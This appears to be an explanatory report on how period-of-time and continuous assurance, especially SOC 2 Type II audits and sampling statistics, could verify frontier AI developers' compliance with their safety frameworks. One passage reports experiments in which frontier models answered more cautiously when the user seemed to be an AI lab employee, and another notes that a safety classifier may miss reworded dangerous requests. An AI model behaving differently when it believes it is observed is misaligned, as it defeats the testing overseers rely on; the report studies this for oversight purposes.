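# Continuous and period-of-time assurance as models for verifying AI developers

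## What assurance over a period means, and why frequent releases strain it

In accounting, assurance is a service in which an independent professional examines something an organization is responsible for and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it but cannot check it themselves. The most familiar example is an audit of a company's accounts, but the same method works for non-financial claims, such as a cloud provider's claim that it protects its customers' data. Researchers and some AI companies now want to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, to check their claims that they follow their own published rules for handling severe risks. Assurance can cover a single day or a period of months, or it can be continuous. The choice matters a good deal when a developer releases a new model every few weeks or months.

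### The parts of an engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) sets the general rules for assurance outside the audit of accounts. It defines an assurance engagement as work in which a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of readers other than the responsible party.

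Suppose a developer promises not to release any model until a named officer has read the test results for dangerous capabilities and signed a form. The developer is the responsible party. The auditor, called the "practitioner" in the standards, examines whether the developer keeps the promise. The intended users are those who will act on the auditor's conclusion, perhaps a government or a business customer. According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, an engagement meets the assurance framework only if it has at least one intended user besides the responsible party.

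The subject matter is the signing procedure and the record of its use. In an attestation engagement, the developer evaluates these and states the result, for instance that every release last year had a signature. The auditor then gives a conclusion on whether that statement is free of material error. In a direct engagement, the auditor evaluates the and procedure and record instead of the developer.

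Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor judges against, and much of the difficulty with AI developers starts with them. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant to readers' decisions and complete, meaning that they omit nothing likely to affect those decisions. They must also be neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, and an auditor who sees at the outset that the criteria are unsuitable must decline the engagement unless a law requires it. For example, "A named officer signs before release" easily qualifies, but "We take appropriate care before release" does not, because two competent auditors could read the same file and disagree, with no way to settle it.

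The IAASB also has auditors consider who selected the criteria, and it considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the readers helped choose them. When the criteria are a developer's safety rules, the developer wrote them.

The IAASB describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", so the auditor has to decide how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the controls worked. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

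Limited and reasonable assurance can involve very different amounts of work. The AUASB's *Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2022), an Australian standard with no international equivalent, sets out the difference. In a limited engagement, the practitioner ordinarily just talks to staff, watches the system run and walks through some instances of each important control. In a reasonable engagement, the practitioner also repeats the procedure independently or follows up records on a test basis. A reader who sees "independent assurance" and doesn't check the level may well mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

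### Design, operation and time

A control, such as the officer's signature, is a procedure or technical mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Its design may be poor, for example if the officer sees only a summary or answers to the executive who wants the release. The design may also be fine but the signing step skipped. Auditors use "operating effectiveness" to mean whether people and systems carried out a control as designed, and they call each failure to do so a deviation, or exception.

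In point-in-time assurance, an auditor concludes whether, on a date such as 30 June, an organization's controls were suitably designed and, if the engagement goes that far, had been put into effect. In period-of-time assurance, the auditor concludes whether the controls worked throughout a period, such as 1 January to 31 December. This takes longer because, according to the AUASB, learning that a manual control was in place at one moment provides no evidence that it operated at any other. Evidence from one moment can count for more with an automated control, because software does the same thing each time, but the auditor must first test who can change the program and who has access to it. This might apply to a release gate built into a developer's deployment software, but it would not apply to a committee meeting.

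The AUASB's rules for periods affect how a company that changes quickly can be assessed. A report on operating effectiveness ordinarily covers at least six months. If a client wants a shorter period, the auditor should ask why, whether the control will operate often enough, and whether the client chose the period to avoid awkward months. A significant change to the system of controls can justify a shorter period. If a control changes partway through, the auditor tests both the old version and the new, and considers whether the new one has run long enough to judge. A control that nothing triggered, such as an emergency procedure for a stolen model, can still pass if there is good evidence that the organization was watching for the trigger and that it never occurred. Evidence that an important control worked last year does not count toward this year's conclusion or justify testing the control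 less.

Release approvals are rare by audit standards. A developer might approve a dozen models a year, while a large company approves thousands of payments. The AUASB suggests that it may be appropriate to examine every instance of a control that runs only quarterly or so, and an auditor could do the same with releases, which would remove the uncertainty of sampling. Each exception would also matter more, because a single release that skipped the procedure may be the most important one.

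Some controls leave no record, so the auditor can test them only by asking about them and watching them operate. The AUASB warns that this inquiry and observation may itself trigger a control that may not operate at other times. AI models add a version of this problem. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the identity it presented to them. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, so they do not invalidate model testing in general, but they do weaken any control whose only evidence is a model's behavior under test.

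### Monitoring belongs to the organization, auditing to the auditor

Continuous monitoring and continuous auditing often use the same tools, but different people run them. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (third edition, 2025), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), assigns monitoring to management and auditing to auditors. The people who run a process, and the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, set up automated tests that flag activity outside the expected pattern. Auditors use technology to keep assessing risks and controls for themselves, and they also test whether management's monitoring is reliable. The IIA thinks that better monitoring reduces the amount of auditing needed. But if auditors take over the monitoring, they may impair their independence, because they would then be checking their own work.

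The IIA is writing for internal auditors, who work for the organization's board and management. An outside reader therefore also needs to know whether the checker is independent of the organization. A live dashboard that a developer maintains and shares with a regulator is only monitoring, however often it updates, unless an independent party tests what feeds it.

Continuous assurance can consist of tests run at regular intervals. The IIA describes daily tests for duplicate invoices, payroll tests every pay period, and monthly scans for software patches. How often a test runs should depend on the level of risk and the pace of the business, among other things. For a frontier developer, the natural interval seems to be from one model release to the next, though security controls also have to work every day in between.

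### What a safety framework promises

The developer's published rules are called a safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework's main purpose as keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier systems to an acceptable level. These risks are typically catastrophic, such as chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, surveyed such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring parts, including model evaluations during training and before and after deployment, some internal and external oversight of whether the company carries out the policy, and a process for updating it.

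Several of these promises are easy to turn into testable controls. If the framework requires evaluations before release, an auditor can compare the date on the results with the release date. If it restricts access to model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the auditor can inspect access lists and logs. If it requires sign-off, the auditor can look for a signature or a record in the meeting minutes. If it requires incidents to be reported within a set number of days, the auditor can count the days between the incident and the report.

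Other promises are hard to test. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so the company complies whether or not it asks anyone. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". These are poor criteria by the IAASB's standard, and an auditor who accepted them as they stand could do little more than a superficial check.

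One remedy is to rewrite optional clauses as conditional ones, which specify what would trigger a consultation. Another is to translate each commitment into an objective with a list of controls under it. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after deployment. The controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release. An assessor can mark each one yes or no. The translation costs money, and a company may have to redo it for the next review. Rigid controls can also slow the company's response to new risks.

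Even a perfect translation only helps establish whether the company does what its framework promises. Homewood and colleagues call this compliance and distinguish it from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A developer with a weak framework can therefore get a clean compliance report by keeping weak promises. Krywko reported that there is also no standard yet for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves, so the auditor's methods are unsettled too.

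### The arithmetic of delay

Even with testable promises and a competent auditor, timing is still a problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems change constantly, through adjustments to the model, the software around it and the behavior of users. A conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead in some respects within days or weeks, so they propose matching the schedule of review to the rate of change. Ordinary period reports are issued much less often than these systems change.

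Suppose the audit period is the calendar year and the auditor publishes its report six weeks after the period ends. If a developer releases a model on 1 January 2027, the report comes out in mid-February 2028, so readers first learn whether the developer followed its rules for that model about 13.5 months after the release. If the report shows that nobody signed the form, the public will have been using the model for more than a year, and the developer may already have replaced it. With half-year periods and the same reporting lag, the wait is about 7.5 months.

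For a model released on the last day of the period, the report comes out only six weeks later. In general, with a period of P months and a reporting lag of L months, the report comes out P − t + L months after a release made t months into the period. The longest delay is P + L, the shortest is L, and the average is P/2 + L if releases fall evenly through the period.

On the day before the report on 2027 arrives, the latest report a reader has is the one on 2026, whose evidence is between 13.5 and 25.5 months old. A developer that had released a model every two months from 1 January 2027 would by then have seven models that no report covers. If each report covered half a year instead, the developer would have four such models on the day before the report on the first half of 2027 arrives.

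| Audit period (report six weeks after it closes) | Longest wait for a new model | Average wait | Newest evidence just before the next report | Oldest evidence just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 13.5 months | 7.5 months | 13.5 months old | 25.5 months old |
| Half-year | 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months old | 13.5 months old |
| Quarter | 4.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months old | 7.5 months old |

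Shorter periods solve only part of the problem. A quarter is less than the six months that the AUASB regards as the ordinary minimum, and the reason for that minimum applies here too. A developer that releases a model every two months would sign off only one or two in a quarter, which is thin evidence that a procedure works reliably. Shortening the period also doesn't remove the six-week reporting lag, which is long enough for a fast developer to release another model.

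A period report covers a developer's controls rather than its models, so an old report can still offer some evidence about a newer release. If a procedure worked for eight releases in a row, it probably worked for the ninth. This is the best reason to value old reports, but readers make that inference at their own risk, since the AUASB does not let an auditor count last year's evidence toward this year's conclusion. The inference also holds only while the controls stay the same. A model that crosses a new danger threshold should trigger new safeguards, which earlier reports cannot have covered, so the inference is weakest for the releases that outsiders would most want to know about.

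Other industries also have systems that change between audits, and they have tried longer tests, monthly reporting and automated evidence. Did any of these give outsiders an assessment that was both independent and recent, and would it work for a safety framework when the next model is only weeks away?

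## SOC 2 Type II: how an auditor tests controls across several months

Companies that store or process other firms' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, often have to convince their customers that the data are safe. Many use a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls worked over a period of months. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and "Type II" is also written "Type 2".) OpenAI and Anthropic already hold such reports for some of their products.

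### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. When a company outsources its payroll, its auditor still has to check the payroll figures, but the payroll firm can't host a separate auditor for every customer. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for the US accounting profession, issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one auditor examine the payroll firm's controls and report to all the customers' auditors. The AICPA's *Service Organizations*, a guide to applying SAS 70, places these reports "in the context of an audit of financial statements".

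*AS 2601*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, still defines the two kinds of SAS 70 report. The first, which auditors now call Type I, gave assurance about the controls at a point in time, and the second, now called Type II, added tests of whether those controls operated effectively.

Customers also came to treat SAS 70 reports as evidence of data security, although SAS 70 had no criteria for it. In 2011 the AICPA separated the two uses, keeping the financial purpose in SOC 1 reports and moving security and related matters to SOC 2 reports. The audit firm Schellman noted in *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011) that a SOC 1 auditor can examine whichever controls matter to the customers' accounts, while the subject of a SOC 2 examination is partly fixed in advance because the company has to use the AICPA's own principles. SOC 2 auditors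 now work under two sections of the AICPA's attestation standards. AT-C 105 contains the rules common to all attestation work, and AT-C 205 covers examinations that give reasonable assurance.

The principles are now the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, but *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that the criteria did not change and still do not define the controls. For example, a company might have to remove access that people no longer need, but it decides how. One company could run a script every night, another could use a monthly checklist, and both can get a clean report.

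Under SOC 2, the company chooses its controls, but they have to meet criteria written by an outside body. Safety frameworks have no such external criteria.

In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the auditor concludes that METR had suitably designed its controls as of 1 August 2025 to meet its security commitments, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". A Type I auditor does not test that condition, whereas a Type II auditor has to test whether the controls operated effectively throughout the period the report covers.

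### The engagement, step by step

Suppose a frontier developer commissions a SOC 2 Type II report, and one of the developer's controls requires IT staff to remove a departing employee's access to the model weights within one working day.

The developer first sets the scope by choosing a system, which may be a single product, and one or more of the five categories. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to calling SOC 2 a certification because an engagement can cover any combination of categories, so companies with SOC 2 reports have not all "done the same things". The choice of system matters as much. METR's report, for example, covers the platform on which it runs model evaluations but excludes its developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

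Management then writes a description of the system and an assertion about it. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management in a Type II engagement asserts that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable* includes extracts from the AICPA's guide for auditors, *SOC 2 reporting on an examination of controls at a service organization* (2022), and from an earlier edition. One extract requires management to have a reasonable basis for its assertion, so the developer can't simply rely on the auditor to find out whether the assertion is true.

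If the auditor finds that the company never implemented a control in the description, the guide allows the auditor to ask management to delete that control. The remaining controls must still satisfy the criteria, but readers of the report may never learn that the company had claimed a control it didn't have. When management discloses a system incident of the kind the description criteria define, however, the auditor is likely to conclude that it resulted from controls that were badly designed or did not operate.

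The periods covered by Type II reports also vary widely. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a British IT company, covers the twelve months from August 2024 to July 2025, whereas ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a travel company, covers only December 2024 to February 2025. The accounting firm Schneider Downs, in *What should you consider when determining SOC report testing period*, gives much the same rule as the AUASB, with a six-month minimum that an auditor may relax for a first report or after major changes to the system. A frontier developer that keeps making major changes could repeatedly ask to use this exception, and its auditor would have to decide when to stop allowing it.

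Next the auditor does a walkthrough, following one case from beginning to end. Here the auditor might trace one employee's departure in March from the resignation letter to the log entry that shows the account closing. Under the AICPA guide, the auditor can also ask whether the control ever failed to operate during the period, and whether different kinds of cases follow different routes. Contractors, for instance, may leave without the personnel department hearing of it.

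The auditor now needs the population, the full list of people who left during the period, and has to check that it is complete, because a sample can't include a name that is missing from the list. One way is to compare the personnel department's list with the payroll. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applies the same idea to AI in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). It advises auditors to obtain an inventory of every model that the company developed or modified during the audit period and to check it against training logs and deployment pipelines before drawing a sample. This would matter for a safety framework that covers internal use, since a list of releases could easily omit a model that staff use but the company never releases.

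The auditor then draws a sample and tests it, using some mix of four methods:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the IT staff how and when they close accounts.
- Observation: the auditor watches them close one.
- Inspection: for each leaver in the sample, the auditor compares the leaving date with the time on the log entry.
- Reperformance: the auditor carries out the procedure independently, for instance by matching the list of leavers against the list of active accounts and seeing whether the result agrees with the company's own.

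Inquiry and observation are weak on their own because staff may follow the procedure only while an auditor is around. Inspection and reperformance can reveal what happened in a month when the auditor was not there, provided the records are genuine.

Finally, the auditor forms an opinion on each of the three matters in management's assertion. Pawlicki says the level of assurance is the same as in an audit of financial statements. The auditor can give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions, if they judge that the controls still met the criteria in all material respects.

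### The parts of the report

A SOC 2 Type II report has four main parts: the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, the description of the system, and a list of the controls with the auditor's tests and the results. The opinion is short and mostly standard wording. The list shows whether the auditor inspected the closing of accounts or only asked about it, so a customer who skips it misses most of the evidence.

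METR's auditor restricts the use of its SOC 2 report to METR's management, current and prospective users of the platform, business partners, practitioners who serve them, and regulators, and expects readers outside METR to understand the system and the criteria. The general public can read a shorter SOC 3 report, which the Journal of Accountancy described in 2011 as management's assertion, a brief description of the system and the accountant's opinion. The restriction makes sense for a cloud service, because its customers bear most of the risk and can ask for the report. But the risks in an AI developer's safety framework fall largely on people who are not its customers, and they would not ordinarily see a SOC 2 report on those controls.

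### How much a clean sample proves

Because the auditor tests only some of the cases, a control may have failed in others. A little algebra shows how often.

Let p be the share of all departures in which IT staff closed the account late. If the auditor draws one departure at random, the chance that it was on time is 1 − p. If the auditor draws n departures from a large population, the chance that all of them were on time is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a sample without exceptions becomes. The upper bound on p is the value at which such a sample would have had only a small chance, α, of occurring:

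(1 − p)^n = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n).

Auditors who want 95% confidence set α at 0.05. If they find no exceptions in 25 items, the upper bound on the exception rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3%, and if they find none in 60 items, it is about 4.9%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's guide to audit sampling, gives the same bounds and also covers samples with exceptions.

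| Sample size | Upper bound, no exceptions | Upper bound, one exception | Upper bound, two exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Suppose a company made 10,000 changes to access rights during the year, and the auditor tested 25 of them and found no exceptions. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on failures among all 10,000 changes is about 1,100, though the true number may well be zero. A sample of 25 is also poor at catching a control that fails occasionally. If 2% of the changes went wrong, it would still show no failures about 60% of the time, and a sample of 60 would show none about 30% of the time.

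The 5% is the chance that the auditor trusts a control that fails as often as the bound. The corresponding error in the PCAOB's *AS 2315* is assessing control risk too low. An auditor who accepts a 10% chance instead gets a smaller bound from the same evidence, 8.8% for a clean sample of 25. Auditors may also choose sample sizes by judgment instead of the formula, but under auditing standards the sample should be about as large as a statistical one.

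The formula assumes that the auditor selected the items at random. If the IT staff pick the 25 files, or the auditor takes the first 25 in the drawer, the calculation is invalid. The formula also assumes that the population is large compared with the sample, because in a small population each item tested removes a noticeable part of the uncertainty.

The items should also be of one kind. A random sample lets an auditor put an upper limit on the average failure rate across the whole population, but applying that limit to one part of the population assumes that the control works equally well throughout. Suppose a daily check lapses for two weeks in August while the person who runs it is on holiday. An auditor who picks 25 days at random from the year has more than one chance in three of missing the lapse entirely. Similarly, a control may work for ordinary staff departures but fail when a researcher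 leaves in a hurry to join a competitor, which is the kind of departure that should worry a developer most.

Model releases are few enough for an auditor to inspect every one, so the formula is useful only for predicting the next. If eight releases in a row had the required sign-off, and they behave like random draws from an unchanging process, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%. The process may also change, since commercial pressure differs from one release to the next.

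### Why one test of an automated control may be enough

Suppose the developer replaces its IT staff's manual procedure with a script that closes an employee's account as soon as the personnel department records their departure. Testing 25 departures would then mostly repeat one test, so the auditor can learn nearly as much from a single case, or from one case for each path through the script. Under the AICPA guide, the auditor also determines whether a control depends on others that need testing, which here means the controls over changes to the script. If an engineer could have rewritten the script in May without approval, a successful test in March is no evidence that it worked in June.

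Some safeguards in a safety framework are automated but not predictable in this way. A classifier, a model that screens users' requests and blocks dangerous ones, runs the same software every time, but each request is different. If it blocks one request about nerve agents, it may not block a reworded version. A single test can show that the developer has switched the classifier on, but measuring how well it works takes many varied attempts, which may need repeating when the developer changes the classifier or the model it protects.

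### What a clean report leaves open

Even if the auditor has done every test properly (and Pawlicki warns of accountants who allegedly signed boilerplate reports without doing any), a clean opinion covers less than customers may suppose. The most obvious limit is that the auditor has no duty to examine anything outside the system in the description. A company can therefore have a clean report on its main product while a forgotten test server outside that system holds a copy of the same data.

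Another limit is that the examination may not cover suppliers' controls. When a company relies on a supplier for part of its system, management can choose the inclusive method, which includes the supplier's controls in the examination, or the carve-out method, which leaves them out. METR carved out Amazon Web Services, which hosts its platform. The auditor assumed that Amazon had certain types of controls but did not evaluate them, and the description does not disclose Amazon's actual controls. METR reviews Amazon's own attestation reports at least once a year, but a reader who wants to assess the whole system has to read the supplier reports too, each with its own period and reporting lag. Similarly, if an AI developer keeps its model weights on rented machines, a carve-out would leave the physical security of those machines to the supplier's report.

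Some controls are the customer's responsibility, and auditors call these complementary user entity controls. A cloud provider can restrict a customer's account to people with the right password, but it can't stop the customer from sharing the password or forgetting to remove former staff. The provider lists what it expects of its customers, and its auditor considers whether the list is complete and accurate. The auditor does not test whether any customer does these things, so a customer who never reads the list may be relying on a control that nobody operates.

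Time is the most important limit for fast-moving developers. METR's auditor signed its report on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date the report covers, 1 August. That lag is about three times the six weeks assumed in the earlier delay calculation. This is one report, from an organization of about 30 people, but it shows that six weeks may be optimistic. The auditor also warns that conditions may change and compliance may deteriorate after the examination date.

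Customers often ask for a bridge letter to cover the months since the last report. In it, management typically states that it knows of no material changes to its controls since the period ended. Schneider Downs notes that management issues the letter, so the customer gets the company's word without an auditor's tests. A frontier developer would also have trouble deciding what to write. If it has released two models since June, it might truthfully say that its release procedure has not changed, even though the risks the procedure has to handle have grown a great deal.

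Meanwhile, the company can keep advertising the old report. A company may display the AICPA's SOC logo for twelve months from the date of its report, according to a notice in Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2024). With a reporting lag as long as METR's, the company could still have the logo on its website more than 16 months after the audited period ended.

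### The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 Type II report for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous report covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods. The latest report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out only processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Customers need an account to read the report.

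The products in scope are mostly ones that organizations buy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, the ChatGPT versions for education, healthcare and teachers, the API platform for software developers and the coding assistant Codex. It does not list consumer ChatGPT or the systems on which OpenAI trains its models, although a list of products might omit the training systems even if the auditor had tested some of their controls.

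Anthropic likewise lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and provides copies on request, but the public list has no dates. TX-RAMP, the program Texas uses to vet cloud services, states in its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) that Claude for Enterprise runs in a production environment covered by Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II assessment. Anthropic (2026) also says in its account of its voluntary commitments that it uses independent assessors to evaluate its cybersecurity measures.

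Customers use a finished model in a production environment, but training may happen elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors who receive a SOC 2 report from a model provider to confirm that it covers training environments and data pipelines as well as deployment. If it does, the report could be evidence for one part of a safety framework, the promise to protect model weights from theft. An auditor who has tested account removal, access reviews and the handling of intrusions for a year has checked controls for which most frameworks offer only assertions.

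The Trust Services Criteria do not cover most of the rest of a developer's safety framework. They were written to protect systems and data, so a developer could satisfy them while releasing a model without the dangerous-capability tests that its own framework requires. The developer could list its release sign-off in its system description as a control over system changes, and the auditor would test that control, but the auditor could not use the criteria to judge the quality of the dangerous-capability tests.

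Even for the controls that the criteria cover, OpenAI's latest audited period had been over for five months by early December 2026. If the next report covers the year to June 2027, customers won't learn until at least July 2027 whether those controls worked in July 2026.

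## Exceptions in SOC 2 Type II reports and what readers do with them

Almost every Type II report lists some exceptions. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analyzed more than 400 reports that the accounting firm's UK arm issued between 2021 and 2023. Only 2% of the Type II reports had no exceptions, compared with 41% of the Type I reports, so at least 59% of all the reports listed exceptions, whatever the mix of the two types. Only about 20% of all the reports had a qualified opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the company met the criteria except in stated respects. Roughly two-thirds or more of the reports with exceptions therefore still had a clean opinion, which auditors call unmodified or unqualified. KPMG's sample includes SOC 1 and other kinds of report, and 60% of it comes from financial services, so the figures for SOC 2 alone may differ.

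### From a failed test to an opinion

Suppose a frontier developer has 100 internal systems. Every quarter, a manager has to review who has access to each system and remove anyone who no longer needs it, which makes 400 reviews a year. The auditor picks 25 of these reviews at random and asks for the records. The developer produces a signed and dated list for 24 of them but has no record of the other one.

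The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2010) reproduces the international standard for reports like SOC 1. Under this standard, an auditor who can't test a selected item must treat it as a deviation, so a lost record counts the same as a missed review. The auditor may substitute another item only if the test doesn't apply to the first one, for instance because the developer had already shut that system down.

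Next the auditor investigates the nature and cause of the failure and can reach one of three conclusions: the failure falls within the rate the auditor expected and can accept, more testing is needed, or the tests already show that the control did not work. *Demystifying SOC Opinions and Exceptions*, by the cybersecurity company Foresite, gives the same three conclusions for SOC reports.

The auditor uses the cause of a failure to decide where else to look. If the manager was on leave and nobody covered for them, the failure may be isolated. If the software that reminds managers broke in February, the developer probably missed many reviews that quarter, and sampling a few more from the whole year would be a poor way to check. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor can treat a failure as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty,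 that the rest of the population is unaffected.

If the cause of an exception looks isolated, the auditor may enlarge the sample. *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a case in which the auditor tests 15 more people, finds no further error, discloses the exception and still gives an unqualified opinion. In the developer's case, going from 25 reviews to 40 with no further failures would lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 17.6% to 11.3%. The second figure is slightly too low, because the auditor enlarged the sample only after seeing a failure. If an auditor accepts a control after no failures in 25 reviews, or after one in 25 and none in the next 15, a control with an 11.3% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of being accepted, not 5%.

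The auditor may also look for a compensating control, another control that would have dealt with the same risk. For example, the developer might have a script that closes the accounts of people who leave. If the script worked all year, the missed review did not leave former staff with access. People who moved to another team may still have kept their old access, though, because the script only acts on departures.

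The auditor then judges whether the developer still met the criterion, which here is that it removes access people no longer need. This depends partly on numbers, such as the failure rate the auditor decided to tolerate, and partly on what failed and why. If the developer met all the criteria in all material respects, the opinion is unmodified. *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Keiter, says the problems behind a qualified opinion are confined to a specific area, such as change management. An adverse opinion means the failures were so serious and widespread that the controls as a whole did not meet the criteria. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer, which Keiter describes as extremely rare.

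A qualified opinion can be informative. One example opinion in ISAE 3402 concerns an automated check on loan payments that failed because of a programming error. The auditor gives the start and end dates of the failure, names the objective the company missed as a result, and says the check worked when tested after the repair. A customer can use those dates to recheck its own loans.

A company that expects a qualified opinion might ask the auditor to drop the affected area from the engagement. The auditor must first judge the change reasonable, and under the standard, wanting to avoid a modified opinion may not be a good enough reason.

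### Why a clean report still lists the exception

The auditor considers materiality (whether a failure is important enough to affect the conclusion) when forming the opinion but not when listing test results. ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to report deviations even when the company achieved the objective, because a failure that is minor for most customers may be serious for one of them, and the auditor doesn't know each customer's circumstances to judge this for them.

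The PCAOB's *AU Section 9324 Service Organizations*, an archived interpretation from 1995, requires auditors to disclose the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions, whether or not the company achieved the control objective. It covers only exceptions that could be relevant to the customers' auditors, and it does not require the auditor to give the size of the population sampled. A reader who sees "1 of 25" may therefore be unable to tell whether the company carried out 400 reviews that year or 40,000.

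Moschella, an accountant at Keiter, gives an example entry in which two of 25 workstations had no antivirus software and four of 25 were not set to update it automatically. If the auditor chose the workstations at random, the 95% upper bounds on the shares of all workstations with these problems are about 23% and 33%, respectively. A customer may reasonably find those figures unacceptable even if the auditor had good grounds for a clean opinion, such as other controls that also protect against malware.

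### What one missed review in 25 can mean

In the developer's original sample, the failure rate is 1/25, or 4%. Allowing for one failure, the earlier formula for the 95% upper bound becomes:

(1 − p)^25 + 25p(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 17.6%.

(The AICPA's table, quoted earlier, rounds this up to 17.7%.) If the sample is typical, the developer missed about 16 of its 400 reviews, and at the upper bound it would have missed about 70.

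These figures are the same whichever review the developer missed. Suppose it was the first-quarter review of a website with training videos for staff. The manager did the second-quarter review on time and found nobody to remove. At worst, someone watched a video they didn't need to see, so a reader doesn't need to look into the exception further.

Now suppose the missed review covered a store of model weights. With quarterly reviews, an unneeded permission can last about three months, or about six if one review is missed. Two contractors finished their work in January and kept their access until the end of June. The script didn't close their accounts because the personnel department doesn't keep records on contractors. The only remaining control was an alert for unusually large downloads. How serious the exception is depends on whether that alert worked and whether the logs show that either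 contractor opened the files.

A random sample could easily have missed this failure. If the developer has two stores of weights, only eight of its 400 reviews cover them, and a random sample of 25 has a 59% chance of including none of the eight. For controls this important, the auditor should test all eight and sample the rest.

Failures in access controls are also common. KPMG found that access controls made up 8% of all controls but 17% of exceptions. It recommends automating more of them, partly because 89% of the exceptions in tests of operation involved manual controls. But only 12% to 15% of all controls were automated, so manual controls had little more than their share of exceptions. Automation probably helps, but these figures are weak evidence that it does.

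### What management's response is worth

Management can respond to each exception, usually in a separate section at the end of the report. ANS, a British IT company, included such a section in its reports for the year to July 2024 and the following year. Both times, the auditor gave an unmodified opinion and stated that it had not applied its procedures to the responses. In the later report, the responses come after about 125 pages of criteria, controls and tests.

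The auditor leaves the responses out of the opinion mainly because of timing. The opinion covers controls between two dates, while a response usually describes what the company did, or plans to do, after the auditor found the problem. To confirm that a new reminder system works, the auditor would have to see it run for a while, which normally means waiting for the next report. If the company fixes the control early enough in the period, the auditor can test it before and after the fix, as in the loan example.

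The auditor is still partly responsible for what the responses contain. Linford & Co's *What is Section 5 of the SOC 2?* explains that the auditor reads the section to make sure it isn't misleading but won't ask for evidence of the claims in it. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor may ask the company to remove or restate repair plans or promotional claims that it can't reasonably substantiate. If the company refuses, the auditor can withhold the report or withdraw from the engagement.

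A good management response can give the reader more information than the exception does. KPMG advises management to establish whether the same failure occurred elsewhere in the population, which other controls worked in the meantime, whether the failure led to any harm, and who will repair the control and by when. The developer could check all 400 of its access reviews in a few days and replace the upper bound of 17.6% with an actual count. The reader would have to trust the count, but could ask the auditor to verify it.

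Weaknesses that will only matter later may not appear in the report. A 2002 interpretation in the PCAOB's archive considers a company that was processing data correctly but had no adequate disaster recovery plan. The auditor did not have to report this, because it did not affect processing during the period, but could advise management to disclose it in the unaudited section. The interpretation was for reports used in financial audits. If auditors applied the same reasoning to a safety framework, a report could omit that a developer's safeguards suit its current models but not the one in training, even if the developer plans to release the new model the month after the report comes out.

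### When the auditor could not test a control

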